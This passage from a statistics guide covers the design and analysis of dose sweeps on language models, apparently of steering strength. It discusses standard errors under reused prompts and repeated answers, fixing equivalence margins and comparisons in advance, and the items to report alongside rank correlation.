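The standard deviation should come from pilot answers near the top, because it can change along the curve. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points when the model gave the desired answer 95 per cent of the time. For models that gave it less often, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points.

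### Reusing prompts and repeating answers

Asking the same prompts at both doses usually removes much of the noise from the comparison. Miller's formulas separate what remains into two parts. In a sweep with n prompts and K answers to each prompt at each dose,

standard error = √((ω² + 2σ²/K) / n)

Here σ² is the variance among answers to one prompt at one dose, and ω² measures how much the true effect of raising the dose varies between prompts.

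Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 225, with 144 from differences between prompts and 81 from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the prompts' true mean ratings at doses 8 and 9 correlate at 0.9, ω² is 2 × 144 × (1 − 0.9), or 28.8. Each design below collects 200 answers per dose.

| Prompts and answers at each dose | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one answer each, different prompts at the two doses | 1.5 |
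| 200 prompts, one answer each, same prompts at both doses | 1.0 |
| 50 prompts, four answers each, different prompts at the two doses | 2.6 |
| 50 prompts, four answers each, same prompts at both doses | 1.2 |
| One prompt, 200 answers, same prompt at both doses | 5.4 |

A researcher who treated the single prompt's answers as independent evidence about prompts in general would calculate a standard error of 0.9 instead of 5.4. The smaller figure is correct only for that prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks σ²/K but leaves ω² unchanged, so the standard error with 50 shared prompts can't fall below 0.76. For a fixed total number of answers, using more prompts never increases the standard error under this formula and usually reduces it.

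When good prompts are scarce, sampling each one repeatedly can still help a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on shared questions and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Wang expects averaging to help more when the two models are similar. Neighbouring doses of one vector may often be similar enough, though perhaps not where the text starts to break down.

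Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for repeats, because it changes the behaviour the sweep is meant to measure. In an example from Miller, setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness within questions but triples the smallest achievable variance, because intermediate probabilities become 0 or 1.

Paraphrases of a prompt aren't independent prompts either. Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions, so the sample size was 30, not 180. The sweep by Taimeskhanov and colleagues had 384 answers at each strength but only 12 prompts. With the variances assumed here, the mean from that design would have a standard error of 3.5 as an estimate for prompts in general, compared with 0.8 for 384 independent answers. The design was adequate for seeing the broad shape of a curve, but not for testing whether its last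 step is within a few points of zero.

A mixed model can analyse all the doses together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fitted a mixed model to six language models' answers to the same 1,497 questions. Including a separate effect for each question lowered the standard error of a comparison from 0.0157 to 0.0130. That model assumes every pair of conditions is equally correlated. In a sweep, doses 8 and 9 will probably resemble each other more than doses 0 and 9 do, so the researcher should calculate the standard error of the last step directly from each prompt's change over that step.

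Answers at the same dose can also be dependent because they share conditions, such as the server they ran on. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about three points between server instances. If dose 8 ran on one server and dose 9 on another, a difference of that size could use up most of a five-point margin. Running the doses together, in random order, prevents this.

### Fixing the margin and the top range in advance

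An equivalence test controls false claims only if the margin doesn't depend on the result. With 50 answers at each dose, the expected interval of −4.0 to 5.9 fails with a margin of five points and passes with a margin of six, so a researcher who picks the margin afterwards can get either result. Kaplan planned around a threshold of five points but acknowledges not fixing it before the measurements. For comparisons with no detectable shift, Kaplan instead reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval, so readers can apply their own margin.

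Choosing which doses to compare after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Suppose the true curve rises by exactly five points at each of eight steps, so it has no plateau under a five-point margin. With 200 independent answers at each dose, a step chosen beforehand would wrongly pass as a plateau 5 per cent of the time. But at least one of the eight steps would pass in about 35 per cent of sweeps, and a researcher looking for the flattest stretch would find it.

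The plan should therefore specify the top dose, the earlier dose to compare with it, the margin, and the coherence threshold that ends the working range. The pilot can inform all of these choices, but the final test should exclude the pilot's answers because they influenced the plan. If the results suggest a higher dose is worth testing, the researcher can add one and report it as a second stage.

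### The order of analysis

In the example, the researcher collects 240 answers at each of doses 7, 8 and 9, and 100 at each of the other six doses. The analysis below assumes that the answers are independent.

1. Plot the mean and its interval at every dose, with coherence alongside and a sample of curves for single prompts. An unexpected bend or a group of prompts moving the wrong way would change how to read every later number.
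2. Test the order. In about one sweep in four, chance will put the mean at dose 9 below the mean at dose 8. If the other doses up to 9 are in order, ρ is then 0.98 instead of 1, which is not evidence of a reversal.
3. Estimate the slope at the top. A line through doses 7 to 9 has an expected slope of 1.1 points per unit, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to 2.5.
4. Compare several forms, including one that can turn down, and check how well each predicts the highest doses when fitted without them. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* recommends modelling the curve, in preference to comparing separate doses, once more than five doses are of interest.
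5. Test for a plateau and a reversal. The expected interval from dose 8 to dose 9 is −1.3 to 3.2, which supports a plateau and leaves room for only a small fall. Comparing dose 12 with dose 9 would detect a fall of 4.4 points in 80 per cent of sweeps, or a somewhat larger one if ratings vary more at dose 12.
6. Check the instrument, including whether the rating scale had room to rise. Kaplan also compared two independent sets of answers from each unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so the observed differences show how much of an apparent change could be noise.

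Statisticians disagree about whether to test for any difference among the conditions before comparing particular pairs. Mandujano Reyes recommends it, partly because running many pairwise tests produces false positives. In a simulation of four identical models, at least one of the six uncorrected comparisons was significant 19 per cent of the time. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* warns that the two-step procedure can miss real differences when the overall test isn't significant. Researchers can avoid the dispute by naming a single comparison in the plan, which needs neither an overall test nor a correction. Any other pairs they test do need a correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies the correction across every pair of models, including those a user might not have reported.

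### What to report beside rho

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ρ, the number of dose levels, and whether it ranks single answers or means | Are outputs ordered by dose? |
| Mean and standard error at every dose, with the numbers of prompts and of answers per prompt | All four, at least roughly |
| Slope over the top doses, with its interval and the unit of dose | How steep is the response here? |
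| The forms compared, and their errors at the highest doses when fitted without them | What form does the curve have? |
| Change between the top doses named in the plan, with its 90% interval, the margin, and when the researcher chose it | Where does it stop rising? |
| Coherence at every dose, and the share of answers that are coherent and show the behaviour | Where does it turn down? |
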